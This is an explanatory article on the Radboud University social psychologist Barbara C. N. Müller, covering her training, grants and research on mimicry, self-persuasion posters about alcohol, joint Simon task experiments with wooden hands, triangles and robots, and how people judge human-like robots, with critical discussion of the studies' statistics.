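# Barbara C. N. Müller and her research on people, robots and AI

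## Her training, posts and range of research

Barbara C. N. Müller is a social psychologist and associate professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She mainly studies how people deal with nonhuman things, such as robots, and how people can be brought to change their behaviour. Since 2025 she and colleagues have also argued publicly that universities should not adopt AI products uncritically. She has done nearly all of her research with others, much of it with former supervisors and her own doctoral students.

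Müller has spent her career in Nijmegen, apart from one stay in Munich. The dates here come from her personal website. She completed an MSc in social psychology cum laude at Radboud University in 2008 and started a doctorate there the same year under Rick van Baaren and Ap Dijksterhuis. She defended her dissertation in March 2013. As a postdoctoral researcher in developmental psychology at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, she studied the brain activity that accompanies metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, in children and adults. By September 2013 she was back at Radboud, first in Social and Cultural Psychology and from November 2016 in Communication and Media. In 2014 she also completed a professional training programme in psychosynthesis, a school of psychotherapy.

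Radboud University now lists her as an associate professor at its Behavioural Science Institute and in Communication Science, and as a member of the Works Council, which represents staff in the running of the university. It says she studies human/non-human interactions, as well as social influence applied to sustainability, diversity and health. Critical AI literacy is a newer part of her research.

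Müller's former doctoral students include Sari Nijssen, who worked with her on how people treat robots and defended cum laude in November 2021. Jeroen Loman defended a thesis on persuasion in May 2019. Müller calls herself his first supervisor, but Loman (2019), in *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages*, names Moniek Buijzen and van Baaren as promotors and Müller as copromotor, the Dutch title for a co-supervisor. Both can be true if "first supervisor" means daily supervisor. Shuang Li also completed a doctorate under Müller in 2019. Müller lists five current students, but the latest entries date from September 2023, so some may have finished since.

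### The ideas behind the doctorate

Müller says her doctoral research explored how anthropomorphism, perceived intentionality and perspective taking influence interactions between humans and non-humans. The non-human partners in her experiments on this subject included a wooden hand and moving triangles.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something nonhuman. An office worker who suspects the printer of jamming out of spite is anthropomorphising it, even if she would reject the idea when asked.

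Perceived intentionality is a narrower concept, the belief that a thing moves on purpose towards a goal. If someone watches a robot vacuum cleaner bump along a wall and thinks it is looking for the door, they perceive an intention, but they don't have to believe that the machine feels anything.

Beliefs of this kind can change what people do with their own bodies. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes the evidence. People who swing an arm from side to side move less accurately while they watch another person's arm go up and down, and in one experiment a robot arm did not have this effect. Stanley and colleagues then replaced the arm with a dot, which moved at either a lifelike or an unlifelike pattern of speeds. The pattern did not decide whether the dot disturbed people's movements. What mattered was whether they thought a human or a computer had generated the motion.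 (Believing that a human is behind a movement is not quite the same as believing that the movement has a goal, though the two usually go together.)

Perspective taking is imagining a situation from another agent's point of view. A driver does it when she waits at a junction because she realises that a parked van is blocking a cyclist's view of her car. Taking the perspective of a wooden hand is stranger than taking another person's, because one first has to imagine that the hand has a point of view.

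Describing her later research on robots requires a fourth term, mind attribution, which means judging that something has agency (it can think and control itself) or experience (it can feel). A chess player who says the computer saw the trap coming is attributing agency to it, and a dog owner who worries that the dog is lonely is attributing experience. People can attribute one without the other, so a person may well credit the chess program with planning and still see nothing wrong with switching it off.

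### Mimicry

Van Baaren had worked on behavioural mimicry before Müller began her doctorate, and she later published on it with him. In *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) describe mimicry as unintentionally copying another person's posture or movements, without either person being aware of it. They reserve "imitation" for deliberate copying, but many researchers use that word for both.

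In a 2004 experiment by van Baaren and colleagues, an experimenter and a participant took turns describing advertisements, and afterwards the experimenter dropped some pens. Participants the experimenter had mimicked were more likely to pick them up. In further experiments, mimicked participants were also more helpful to a different experimenter and gave more money to charity.

Müller has contributed to research on both people who imitate others and people who are imitated. Majdandžić, Rauchbauer and colleagues, in *How imitation moves*, cite a 2012 paper by Müller and colleagues as evidence that people behave more helpfully towards someone who has imitated them. In *Empathy is a beautiful thing*, Müller, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) reported that empathy predicted imitation only when the other person was attractive.

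Hale and Hamilton's review found only weak evidence that being mimicked makes people like the mimic. Five of the ten studies they tabulated found a direct link, and they suspected that further null results had gone unpublished. They considered the effect on helping more reliable, but a later experiment casts doubt on that too. In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, a confederate of the researchers either mimicked or "anti-mimicked" 180 women. Donations and willingness to help were much more strongly associated with the women's empathy-related traits than with mimicry. *Psychological Science* has since accepted in principle a direct replication, by Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues, of the 2004 study in *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*.

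Why mimicry might work matters to Müller's research on robots and AI because it affects whether a machine could produce the same response. On one account, people covertly rehearse the movements they see, so they feel closer to a partner who moves as they do. On a rival account, people simply enjoy getting a reliable response to what they do, whatever form it takes.

Majdandžić and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. Participants moved a joystick during what they took to be a live webcam session with two other players, who were actors filmed in advance. One actor matched the participant's movements, in both timing and direction for one group and in timing only for the other. The other actor made unrelated movements. Participants felt closer to the fully matching actor, conformed more to that actor's judgements and favoured that actor when choosing whom to help. Matched timing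 alone had none of these effects, which favours the first account.

That does not necessarily rule out artificial partners, if they move like people. Hale and Hamilton describe a 2005 study by Bailenson and Yee in which a virtual character gave a persuasive speech while copying the listener's head movements. Listeners rated this character as more effective than one that replayed someone else's movements. But in a later experiment from the same line of work, the 80 per cent of participants who noticed the copying found the character less warm and less trustworthy than the others did.

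### Self-persuasion

Müller's second main line of research is on influence in a more everyday sense. In self-persuasion, people come up with their own arguments for a change instead of hearing someone else's. Loman gives the example of his girlfriend, who wants him to exercise and texts him to ask why he has to go to the gym, so that he persuades himself by answering.

Asking people for their own reasons should persuade them better than a lecture. People are less guarded against their own thoughts than against other people's, and they tend to choose the reasons they find most convincing. A question also doesn't threaten their freedom to decide, so it should provoke less reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when someone pushes.

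Müller was working on this before Loman's doctorate began. A 2009 study she led used self-generated arguments to change smoking behaviour. In 2013 she, Sabine Glock and Simone Ritter found that warning labels for smokers raised the perceived risk of smoking more when worded as questions than as statements. In a 2016 study, smokers waited longer before their next cigarette after a television clip with a question about why smoking is bad than after one that gave the reasons.

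In *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages*, a 2018 article with the same title as the dissertation, Loman, Müller and colleagues applied the method to alcohol. They first tested whether a question prompts people to come up with their own arguments. After looking at a poster for ten seconds, 131 participants spoke their thoughts aloud for half a minute. Posters with a question drew an average of 2.03 arguments for drinking less, compared with 0.34 for posters with a statement, and caused less irritation.

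The second experiment measured actual drinking. The researchers fitted out a room as a bar and invited students in pairs, in the late afternoon and evening, telling them they would judge film clips in different surroundings. For an hour the pairs watched five short films, answered dummy questions about them and helped themselves to beer, wine, soft drinks or water from a fridge. A poster behind the television read "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?" for some pairs and "You have to drink less alcohol!" for others, while the rest saw no poster. The analysis covered 122 people, 98 of them women, with an average age of about 20.

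Neither poster affected whether people drank, and about 42 per cent had no alcohol. The difference appeared among the 71 who did drink.

| Condition | People | Pure alcohol, everyone (ml) | Drinkers | Pure alcohol, drinkers only (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question poster | 38 | 11.99 | 24 | 18.98 |
| Statement poster | 44 | 12.26 | 23 | 23.45 |
| No poster | 40 | 15.41 | 24 | 25.68 |

Drinkers in the room with the question poster consumed 6.7 ml less pure alcohol, roughly half a beer, than drinkers with no poster (p = .035, below the usual significance threshold of .05). The comparison with the statement poster was less clear. It reached significance only after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had drunk the week before (p = .095 before the adjustment, .047 after).

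The result is also fragile in other ways. The researchers excluded two people who drank spirits that were not part of the experiment and two from the question group who announced that they meant to drink as much as they could for free. The exclusions are defensible, but when those four people are included, the effect shrinks to a statistically non-significant trend. The table also shows that when non-drinkers are counted, people drank almost the same amount with the question poster as with the statement poster, because fewer people in the statement group drank at all. The evidence for asking rather than telling therefore depends on comparing only the people who drank.

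Loman, de Vries and colleagues (2019), with Müller as last author, ran a follow-up, *Quick question or intensive inquiry*. They gave 149 people three glasses of beer to taste and rate, and secretly weighed what they drank. The same two posters hung either in view throughout the tasting or where participants saw them for only about a minute beforehand. Neither poster changed how much people drank, however long they could see it.

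Inattention may be part of the reason, since 44 per cent of those in the poster groups did not recall seeing one, compared with 11 per cent in the earlier bar experiment. But about three quarters of the people who had the poster in front of them throughout noticed it, and they drank no less. According to the 2019 article, most earlier studies of self-persuasive media messages had low statistical power, meaning too few participants to settle the matter. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that questions prompt people to think of arguments, but only weak evidence that a poster gets them to drink less.

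### Sustainability, diversity and the grants

Müller has extended her interest in persuasion to the environment. In 2015 she published with Tom Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis on self-persuasion about keeping the local environment clean, and sustainable behaviour has since become one of her main subjects. Her grants reflect this change, and her funding has been uneven.

In 2014 the Jacobs Foundation provided about €280,000 for doctoral research on how anthropomorphism develops in infants, the largest grant on which she names herself as main applicant. In the next two years she turned to self-persuasion, mostly with small sums, such as €5,100 for a pilot study on social media and €2,000 to examine how the technique relates to people's view of themselves. A doctoral grant from the Chinese Scholarship Council, on which she was co-applicant, added about €65,000.

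In 2021, Müller qualified for an Aspasia grant of €120,000, which supports the careers of women in science. She qualified through strong evaluations in the 2020 round of Vidi, a grant competition of the Dutch Research Council (NWO). She marks the grant "nomination only". She planned to spend the money on a project about diversity and inclusion in higher education.

The same year she was co-applicant on a €10,000 grant for a serious game (one with a purpose beyond entertainment) meant to strengthen people's confidence that they can behave sustainably. In 2022 she was co-applicant on a much larger grant for a student well-being chatbot. In 2023 NWO gave her €50,000 as main applicant to develop and test a virtual-reality intervention to encourage people to consume less.

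Müller continued to work on her first subject. She supervised Nijssen from October 2015 to September 2020, when most of her new grants were for research on persuasion.

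## Experiments on sharing a task with a non-human partner

Müller and her colleagues measured reaction times to find out whether people treat a wooden hand as a partner. Asking people directly is a poor way to learn this, because few would say that a wooden hand acts on purpose. The researchers used the joint Simon task, in which a person shares a simple job with a partner. Small delays suggest that the person has the partner's actions in mind as well as their own.

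### The Simon task, alone and in pairs

In the ordinary Simon task, one person responds to coloured squares that appear on the left or right of a screen, for example by pressing a left button for blue and a right button for red. The square's position is irrelevant, but people can't quite ignore it. They respond faster and make fewer mistakes when a blue square appears on the left, where its button is, than when it appears on the right. Psychologists call a trial congruent when the square and its button are on the same side and incongruent when they are on opposite sides. The Simon effect is the difference in performance between congruent and incongruent trials.

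The usual explanation is that the square's position automatically activates the response on that side. When a blue square appears on the right, the person begins to prepare a right-hand response even though her instructions call for the left. It takes her time to resolve this conflict before she can respond correctly.

In *Joint Simon effect in movement trajectories*, Sangati, Slors, Müller and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with a computer mouse. Participants clicked on a box in the top left or top right corner of the screen instead of pressing a button. The 19 people in the analysis took an average of 742 milliseconds on congruent trials and 806 on incongruent ones, a Simon effect of 64 milliseconds.

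The effect usually disappears when the person does only half of the task, for example pressing the left button for blue and doing nothing for red. Psychologists call this a go/no-go task. With only one response, she can think of it as pressing "the button" rather than "the left button", and then the position of the square doesn't conflict with it.

In 2003 Natalie Sebanz, Günther Knoblich and Wolfgang Prinz gave the other half of the task to a second person. Each participant still had one colour and one button, so people who ignored their partner should have shown no effect. But the effect returned, and participants responded more slowly when their colour appeared on their partner's side. This slowing is called the joint Simon effect.

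Sebanz and colleagues concluded that each participant mentally represented the partner's action as if it were one of their own options. The participant would then again have both the left and right responses in mind, and the two would conflict. Researchers now call this co-representation. The effect persisted when participants could neither see nor hear their partner respond, so knowing the partner's job seemed to be enough. Knoblich and Sebanz later went further, claiming that people "cannot help representing what other people do", even when it makes their own performance worse.

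If that is right, experimenters can use the task to test indirectly what counts as a partner, by replacing the second person with an object and checking whether the slowing still occurs.

### From a wooden hand to a triangle

In an early experiment, reported in *Does the Human Motor System Simulate Pinocchio's Actions?*, Tsai and Brass (2007) had people share a Simon task with an image of either a human hand or a wooden one. Only the human hand produced the joint effect. Tsai and Brass concluded that the human system for co-representing actions is "biologically tuned".

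Müller, Brass and colleagues (2011) then ran an experiment that changed how people thought about the partner, published as *When Pinocchio acts intentionally like a human, a wooden hand becomes embodied*. Fini, Committeri and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *How Watching Pinocchio Movies Changes Our Subjective Experience of Extrapersonal Space*. Participants first watched a short film clip about either a human or the animated puppet Pinocchio, and tried to form a vivid impression of the character. Then they did the joint task with a human or a wooden partner. After the Pinocchio clip, people co-represented the wooden partner but no longer co-represented the human one.

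The wooden partner produced an effect after one clip but not the other, and its appearance can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that co-representation doesn't depend only on what a partner looks like. The result for the human partner is harder to interpret, because if the clip had merely persuaded people that wooden things can act intentionally, it should not have changed their response to a human.

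Fini, Müller and colleagues suggested that a strong impression of Pinocchio might temporarily suppress people's idea of a biological partner, or make people see a human partner as less similar to themselves. They called both suggestions speculative. A simpler possibility is that people paid more attention to whichever partner resembled the character they had just watched, in which case the clip need not have changed any belief about intentions.

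In their own experiment, Fini and colleagues used the same story to study how people judge distance. They asked 66 students at Ghent University to read a summary of a scene from Disney's *Pinocchio*, watch five minutes of it and rate how absorbed they had been. The students then looked at computer-generated scenes of a courtyard and judged whether a red beach umbrella was near to or far from a figure, either a human-like avatar or a wooden dummy of the same height. In earlier research, people had counted a longer stretch of ground as near when the figure looked able to walk across it.

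The more absorbed students were in the story, the less far "near" extended from the avatar relative to the dummy (r = .32, a moderate correlation). In the least absorbed quarter, "near" extended to 12.5 metres from the avatar and 11.7 from the dummy. In the most absorbed quarter, the distances were 10.9 and 11.3 metres, which did not differ reliably. This change was mainly due to a smaller zone around the avatar, since the dummy's zone was about the same size in both groups. This fits the loss of the joint effect with a human partner in 2011.

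The experiment is weaker evidence than the 2011 one because everybody watched Pinocchio. People who are easily absorbed in stories may simply judge distances differently. The link also weakened to just short of significance (p = .055) when the researchers counted only the questions about whether Pinocchio had a will and intentions of his own and behaved like a normal person.

Another of Müller's 2011 studies challenged the "biologically tuned" account using human partners. White participants co-represented the actions of partners from their own racial group but not those of out-group partners. The difference disappeared when participants first took an out-group member's perspective. McClung, Jentzsch and Reicher (2013), in *Group Membership Affects Spontaneous Mental Representation*, likewise found that people did not represent an out-group partner in a joint task. If these results hold,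 people can fail to co-represent a human partner even though they can co-represent a wooden one.

That left open why the Pinocchio clip had worked. Pinocchio talks, has a face and gets into trouble, and any of this might make him seem like a partner. In 2015 Müller and colleagues reported an experiment with a much simpler character, a triangle, which participants watched moving in a short video. The researchers described its movements as intentional to some participants and unintentional to others. They also asked some participants, but not others, to take the triangle's perspective. Either seeing the movements as intentional or taking the triangle's perspective was enough for people to co-represent its actions.

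The triangle design is the neater test because researchers can change the description while keeping the moving shape the same. But it does not fully separate the two causes. Someone who tries to see a scene as a triangle sees it has accepted, at least for the exercise, that the triangle has a point of view, and may then assume that it also has aims.

Experiments with robots have partly supported the role of intention. *Effect of virtual interactions through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect* (Harada, Arima and Okada, 2025) reviews a 2012 study in which Stenzel and colleagues paired people with a robot. They told some participants that it had cameras, a neural network and enough intelligence to press the button by itself, and told others that it was passively controlled. Only the first description produced a reliable joint effect. In a later study by Ciardo and colleagues, however, people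 showed the effect with a humanoid robot even when an algorithm controlled it. Harada and colleagues suggest that this robot's more human appearance might explain the difference. Wudarczyk, Kirtay and colleagues (2021) summarised the research as showing that people co-represent a non-biological agent if they believe it acts intentionally.

### Does the effect need a partner at all?

Other psychologists doubt that the joint Simon effect has anything to do with partners. They argue that any noticeable event to one side of the participant can produce it. If someone has a single button on her left and something keeps moving or clicking on her right, she may begin to think of her button as the left one by contrast, even if she does not know or care what the thing on her right is doing. The position of the square can then conflict with her response again.

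This account explains why researchers have found the effect with passive partners and with objects. In a related joint task, people showed the same kind of interference with a Japanese waving cat figurine as with another person. Joint effects also appear in animals. Katsu and Okanoya (2025), in *Joint Simon effect in rats*, compared the effects in eight rats working beside a cagemate and beside a stranger. Rats presumably have no elaborate beliefs about their partners' intentions, but they might still keep track of what another rat does.

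The spatial account is harder to reconcile with Müller's experiments. A triangle is on the same side of the screen whether or not people believe its movements are intentional, so a purely spatial explanation would predict the same effect in both cases. Its defenders could plausibly reply that a story or an instruction makes an object more noticeable. But people's beliefs about the object would then help determine how strongly it affects them, which brings the two accounts much closer together. According to Miti, Toppi and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain ERPs alignment during a joint Simon task*, the debate has recently moved away from "social or not", and researchers now tend to treat the effect as a sign of how people combine their own actions with someone else's.

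A more basic problem is the size of the effect. Karlinsky, Lohse and Lam combined 39 studies of the joint Simon task in a 2017 meta-analysis. Sangati and colleagues report that Karlinsky's team found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that detected the effect were more likely to be published. When Karlinsky and colleagues restricted the analysis to studies with large samples, the bias disappeared, but the effect shrank to 0.17 standard deviations (d = 0.17). Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

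The effect's small size matters particularly for Müller's studies because their conclusions depend on comparing one joint effect with another. Showing that a description changes an effect generally takes many more people than showing that the effect exists. When the effect is small, a study with a modest sample can easily find it in one condition and miss it in the other by chance. Her findings were reasonable evidence when she published them, but after the meta-analysis they need large replications.

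### The mouse-tracking study

Müller helped test how robust the effect is. She wrote the 2021 study with Ekaterina Sangati, the philosopher Marc Slors and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, with whom she later worked on AI. They reasoned that if co-representation is automatic and pervasive, it should also appear when people make continuous movements and can watch each other act, as they usually do in everyday life.

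Researchers can see a decision develop by tracking a person's mouse movements. If the person is drawn towards the wrong box before choosing the right one, the cursor bends towards the wrong box. Croker, Jordan and colleagues (2015) had already tracked mouse movements in pairs in *The Effects of Racial Similarity and Dissimilarity on the Joint Simon Task*, and found that people responded more slowly with a partner of a different race. But as Sangati and colleagues point out, both partners in that study did the full Simon task, so each could have shown the ordinary effect without any influence from the other.

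Sangati and colleagues ran three experiments with different people in each. Participants clicked a start button at the bottom of the screen and moved the cursor upwards. When the cursor crossed an invisible line, a red or blue square appeared on the left or right, and they had two seconds to click the box for its colour. Each person in the first experiment did this 640 times.

The first experiment used the ordinary one-person task and produced the 64-millisecond effect described above. The cursor also curved more towards the wrong box on incongruent trials. These results showed that the method could detect a Simon effect. In the second experiment, participants worked alone and responded to only one colour. As expected, the effect disappeared in the 19 people analysed.

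In the third experiment, the joint version, sixty people worked in pairs, with each partner responsible for one colour. The partners sat facing each other at separate computers with a partition between their desks, and both heard who was responsible for which colour. In the online condition, each person saw their own cursor and their partner's moving on the screen. In the offline condition, they saw only their own. The researchers excluded five people, three of whom had responded to the square's position instead of its colour.

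| Version of the task | Congruent (ms) | Incongruent (ms) | Curvature, congruent | Curvature, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, both colours | 742 | 806 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Alone, one colour | 722 | 725 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| In pairs, partner's cursor visible | 758 | 762 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| In pairs, partner's cursor hidden | 751 | 757 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Neither joint condition showed a significant effect in reaction times or curvature, and seeing the partner's cursor made no significant difference. Movement speed showed the same pattern. On incongruent trials, people moved more slowly at first when they were responsible for both colours, but not when they were responsible for only one, with or without a partner.

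Most people with one colour headed straight for their own box from the start, but a few moved straight up first and then curved towards it, as people with both colours had done. Averaging hid this difference, so Sangati and colleagues analysed each participant separately. In the joint experiment, seven people had mostly curved paths. Three of them showed a significant joint effect in their reaction times, and one of those three also showed it in the shape of the path. Among the 48 people who moved straight, only one showed any significant difference, and that person's cursor bent away from the partner's box.

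Only three of the 55 people passed the reaction-time test, and one or two would pass by chance at the threshold the researchers used. But all three belonged to the small group with curved paths, which chance alone would not favour. Co-representation does not easily explain why the same thing happened to people who had no partner. In the second experiment, five of 19 people had curved paths, and two of those five showed a Simon effect. Perhaps they imagined responding to the other colour as well, or the square's position caught their attention. Either could also explain the results of the three people in pairs.

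The seating is the main reason for caution about the overall result. Some earlier studies found the joint effect only when partners sat side by side. Here the partner was straight ahead, so their body did not mark out a left and a right. Sangati and colleagues reply that in the online condition the partner's cursor moved to the opposite side of the screen, which ought to have been noticeable enough. They also point out that seating should not matter if knowing the partner's job is enough to produce the effect, and that earlier researchers had found the effect with partners in separate rooms.

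Their own tentative explanation is that the mouse let people simplify the task. Someone who always moves to the same side no longer has to keep the other side open as an option, so a square that appears there causes little interference. People in pairs might even have moved this way to divide the screen between them. In that case they would be acting together, but the task would not detect it because they would show no joint Simon effect.

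The study by Sangati and colleagues weakens the assumption that people automatically represent another human's part in a task, which made the earlier experiments so striking. If people don't do this automatically, then a missing effect with a wooden hand is little evidence that the wood made the difference. The effect could equally be missing because it is small and unreliable and the conditions were not right for it. Sangati and colleagues do not claim that co-representation never happens. They say that their results can't overturn conclusions from earlier experiments with buttons, and none of their participants had a non-human partner.

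### Newer experiments with people, avatars and robots

The joint effect still appears when people press keys. Miti and colleagues used the meta-analysis to decide how many people to test, then tested 88 students in pairs, side by side at one keyboard. The students took 359 milliseconds to respond when the square appeared on their own side and 369 when it appeared on their partner's, a small but very clear difference (p < .0001). The timing of certain brain responses was also more closely aligned within real pairs than chance would predict. However, the students did not do the one-colour task alone, so the reaction times don't establish how much of the 10-millisecond difference was due to having a partner.

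Harada and colleagues did make that comparison, in virtual reality. Their participants sat in separate rooms and controlled simple avatars with box-shaped heads, which touched virtual buttons. In the 18 people analysed, incongruent trials took 16 milliseconds longer than congruent ones with a partner and 10 milliseconds longer without. The effect was significant only with a partner, and the researchers concluded that avatars can produce a joint Simon effect. But the two effects did not differ significantly (p = .577), so the experiment does not show that the partner made a difference. In a second experiment with 44 people, showing participants where their partner was looking did not change the effect, although the researchers had expected this cue to another person's mind to strengthen it.

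*Co-Representation with Social Robots*, a preprint, uses a task other than the Simon task. People tend to respond more slowly to a target in a place where they, or a partner, have just acted. The researchers used this delay to test whether people keep track of a robot's actions, and reported that they do. Participants always worked with the robot first and with another person afterwards, so practice or tiredness could have affected any comparison between the two partners.

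## How people judge robots that look or seem human

One question in Sari Nijssen's doctorate under Müller was whether people care what happens to robots. In Radboud's announcement of the first results, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Nijssen mentions that soldiers have held funerals for mine-clearing robots. She wanted to know how far such empathy goes.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

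In *Saving the robot or the human?* (2019), Nijssen, Müller and colleagues asked adults to imagine a group of injured people whom they could save by sacrificing one individual. According to the blog post *Caring About Robots* (2019), the individual in the first of two experiments was a human, a human-looking robot or a robot that was plainly a machine. Participants also read either a neutral story about the robot or one that gave it human attributes. They were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or the story had humanised it.

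In the second experiment, some humanising stories gave the robot agency and others gave it feelings. Feelings protected the robot more than agency did.

Markus Paulus, the developmental psychologist at LMU Munich who led the work with Nijssen, concluded that participants granted the robot "a certain moral status". The university's announcement, LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), goes further and describes many participants as ready to sacrifice the injured humans to spare a robot with emotions. That wording makes refusing to sacrifice the robot sound like valuing it above the humans. In the best-known moral dilemma, most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but far fewer would push a large man into its path to stop it. Those who refuse to push him object to harming him themselves, even though they don't think he is worth more than the five. Participants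 who spared the robot may likewise have objected to harming it themselves.

The stories also gave people assumptions to work from. A reader who accepts a story's description of a robot as feeling pain has a good reason to hesitate. So the experiments are better evidence of how much weight people give to a robot's feelings than of whether they believe real robots have any.

People may even protect a robot for reasons that have little to do with the robot. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) examined how people reason about the abuse of different robots. When the robot was six-legged and spider-like, participants mostly argued that nobody can wrong a machine that has no feelings. When it was humanoid, they focused on the abuser's character, and one thought that a person who wants to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people too. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), Yang,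 Ma and colleagues showed 201 people videos of robots being kicked or otherwise physically mistreated. Whether viewers extended moral consideration to a robot depended on how human-like it was, while their own moral values shaped the reasons they gave.

Mamak, in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021), traces the concern about character to Immanuel Kant, who held that a man who shoots his old dog does the dog no wrong but damages his own humanity. Someone who reasons this way about robots could refuse to harm one without granting it any moral status.

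Written dilemmas work well for comparing such considerations because researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same, but they are a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency. The reader has time to think, knows the exact outcome of each choice and loses nothing by sparing the robot. The injured people are anonymous, while the robot has a backstory. At a real accident, bystanders would hear the injured people screaming, and few would know anything about the robot's inner life.

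Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud comes a little closer to how people act. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot when it pretended to be distressed. Feeling guilty about mistreating a robot is still very different from letting a person die to save one. Mamak nevertheless takes the 2019 result seriously as a legal problem, since failing to save a human when one could have done so can be a crime. As one remedy, Mamak considers requiring manufacturers to mark robots so that people can tell them from humans in an emergency.

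Human looks did not always count in a robot's favour. According to IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?*, an article about Nijssen's thesis, adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but distrusted such a robot when their own life was the one that needed saving. (Nijssen, Müller and two colleagues later turned to robots as moral agents, the ones that make the decision, in *Can you count on a calculator?* (2023).)

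### Why a human-like robot might seem threatening

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots better the more human they look, up to a point. When a robot looks almost human, liking drops sharply and recovers only as the resemblance becomes perfect. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley. A common explanation is that a very human-like robot leads people to expect human movement, so they feel uneasy when it moves like a machine.

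Another explanation concerns human–machine distinctiveness, the difference people feel between humans and machines. People value what sets their own group apart from others. On this account, a robot that someone could mistake for a person blurs that difference, so people find it threatening even if it does nothing wrong.

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, tested the second explanation in three online studies with 55, 60 and 67 students. Each student rated pictures of four mechanical robots, four humanoids and four androids. The mechanical robots were obviously machines. The humanoids had arms, legs and a face, but no hair or skin, and the androids were hard to tell from real people. The researchers took the pictures and questions for the first study from earlier research, and used new pictures in the third.

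Participants rated each robot from 1 to 7 on how human it looked ("I could easily mistake the robot for a real person"), its threat to distinctiveness (for example, whether it made them ask themselves how robots and humans differ), and the damage it might do to humans and their identity (for example, "I get the feeling that the robot could damage relations between people").

In the first study, average damage ratings were 2.02 for mechanical robots, 2.56 for humanoids and 4.12 for androids. To find out why androids scored higher, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two conditions can be explained by a third measure.

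The comparison of mechanical robots with androids illustrates the method. Androids scored 2.098 points higher on damage, which is the total effect. They also scored 3.863 points higher on the threat to distinctiveness, and each extra point of threat went with roughly 0.546 extra points of damage. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, about 2.108. Whatever remains is the direct effect:

2.098 (total) = 2.108 (indirect) + (−0.010) (direct)

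The threat to distinctiveness therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference, which Müller and colleagues described as fully mediated. They repeated the analysis for each pair of robot types in each study, and all nine indirect effects were statistically significant.

These data do not establish full mediation. The 99 per cent confidence interval for that direct effect of −0.010 ran from −1.38 to 1.36, so the data are compatible with a direct effect well over half the size of the total. In the third study, the direct effect between mechanical and humanoid robots was small but significant (0.160, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.31), so mediation was only partial.

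The researchers then asked what made androids threaten distinctiveness. Human-like appearance was a significant mediator in eight of nine comparisons. The researchers had chosen the three types of robot for how human they looked, so ratings of appearance were likely to explain the differences between them, which makes this result less informative.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers manipulated the type of robot but only measured the mediators. Students who already disliked a picture may have said for that reason that it blurs the line between humans and machines, which could produce the same results. The students also answered questions with similar meanings about the same picture, which tends to make answers agree. The researchers cite an earlier experiment as causal evidence that too much similarity makes robots seem threatening. Their own three studies are consistent with that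 claim but are weaker evidence of cause.

Perceived damage rose with each step towards human appearance. The studies could not show an uncanny valley, in which liking rises, falls and then recovers, because they compared three types of robot and did not measure liking. The students were not especially alarmed by androids, and gave them average damage ratings between 4.03 and 4.57, close to the midpoint of the scale.

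### Does a mind make it worse?

In the second and third studies, participants also judged whether each robot had 18 mental capacities, seven related to agency and eleven to experience, such as anger and joy. If attributing a mind to robots blurs the boundary between them and humans as appearance does, it should also help explain why androids threaten human distinctiveness.

The support for this was patchy. Each study allowed six tests, one for agency and one for experience in each pair of robot types. In the second study, only the test comparing humanoids with androids on agency was significant, and Müller and colleagues acknowledged that it could be chance. In the third study, three tests were significant, two for agency and the one for experience that compared mechanical robots with androids.

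Counting significant results makes the two studies look more different than they were. These are the indirect effects on the threat to distinctiveness for mechanical robots compared with androids, with 99 per cent confidence intervals:

| Possible mediator | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like appearance | 3.902 (1.82 to 5.12) | 3.720 (2.71 to 5.42) |
| Experience | 1.221 (−0.01 to 2.26) | 0.891 (0.13 to 1.55) |
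| Agency | 0.724 (−0.05 to 1.54) | 0.537 (0.14 to 0.96) |

Both estimates for mind attribution were larger in the second study than in the third, though they narrowly missed significance in the second. A modest effect would produce this pattern if the second study measured it less precisely. The researchers suspected that their samples were too small to detect such an effect.

Even so, the effects of appearance were several times larger, and Müller and colleagues concluded that a robot with a human-like mind is less threatening than one with a human-like body. They recommended that robots for daily use look clearly robotic, like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and show only moderate signs of decision-making or emotion.

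The comparison favoured appearance because students could see what a robot looked like, but a still picture didn't show whether it could plan or suffer. The third study shows that a robot's looks are only loosely tied to the mind people see in it. Students credited its mechanical robots, which this time had heads and arms, with slightly more agency than the humanoids (3.44 against 2.99). The advice about bodies therefore has some support, but testing whether bodies matter more than minds requires an experiment that varies both.

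The researchers also tested whether people who attributed more mind to a robot expected more damage from it. All 12 correlations were positive, but only seven were significant. In the second study, the correlation between agency and expected damage was significant for mechanical and humanoid robots but not androids. In the third, it was significant for humanoids and androids but not mechanical robots. With samples of about 60, such correlations have a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so these differences between the studies may be due to chance.

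Results are clearer when researchers tell people what kind of mind a machine has. In a 2017 experiment, Stein and Ohler had people watch two digital characters in an emotional exchange. Viewers found the characters eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences, a result the researchers called an "uncanny valley of the mind".

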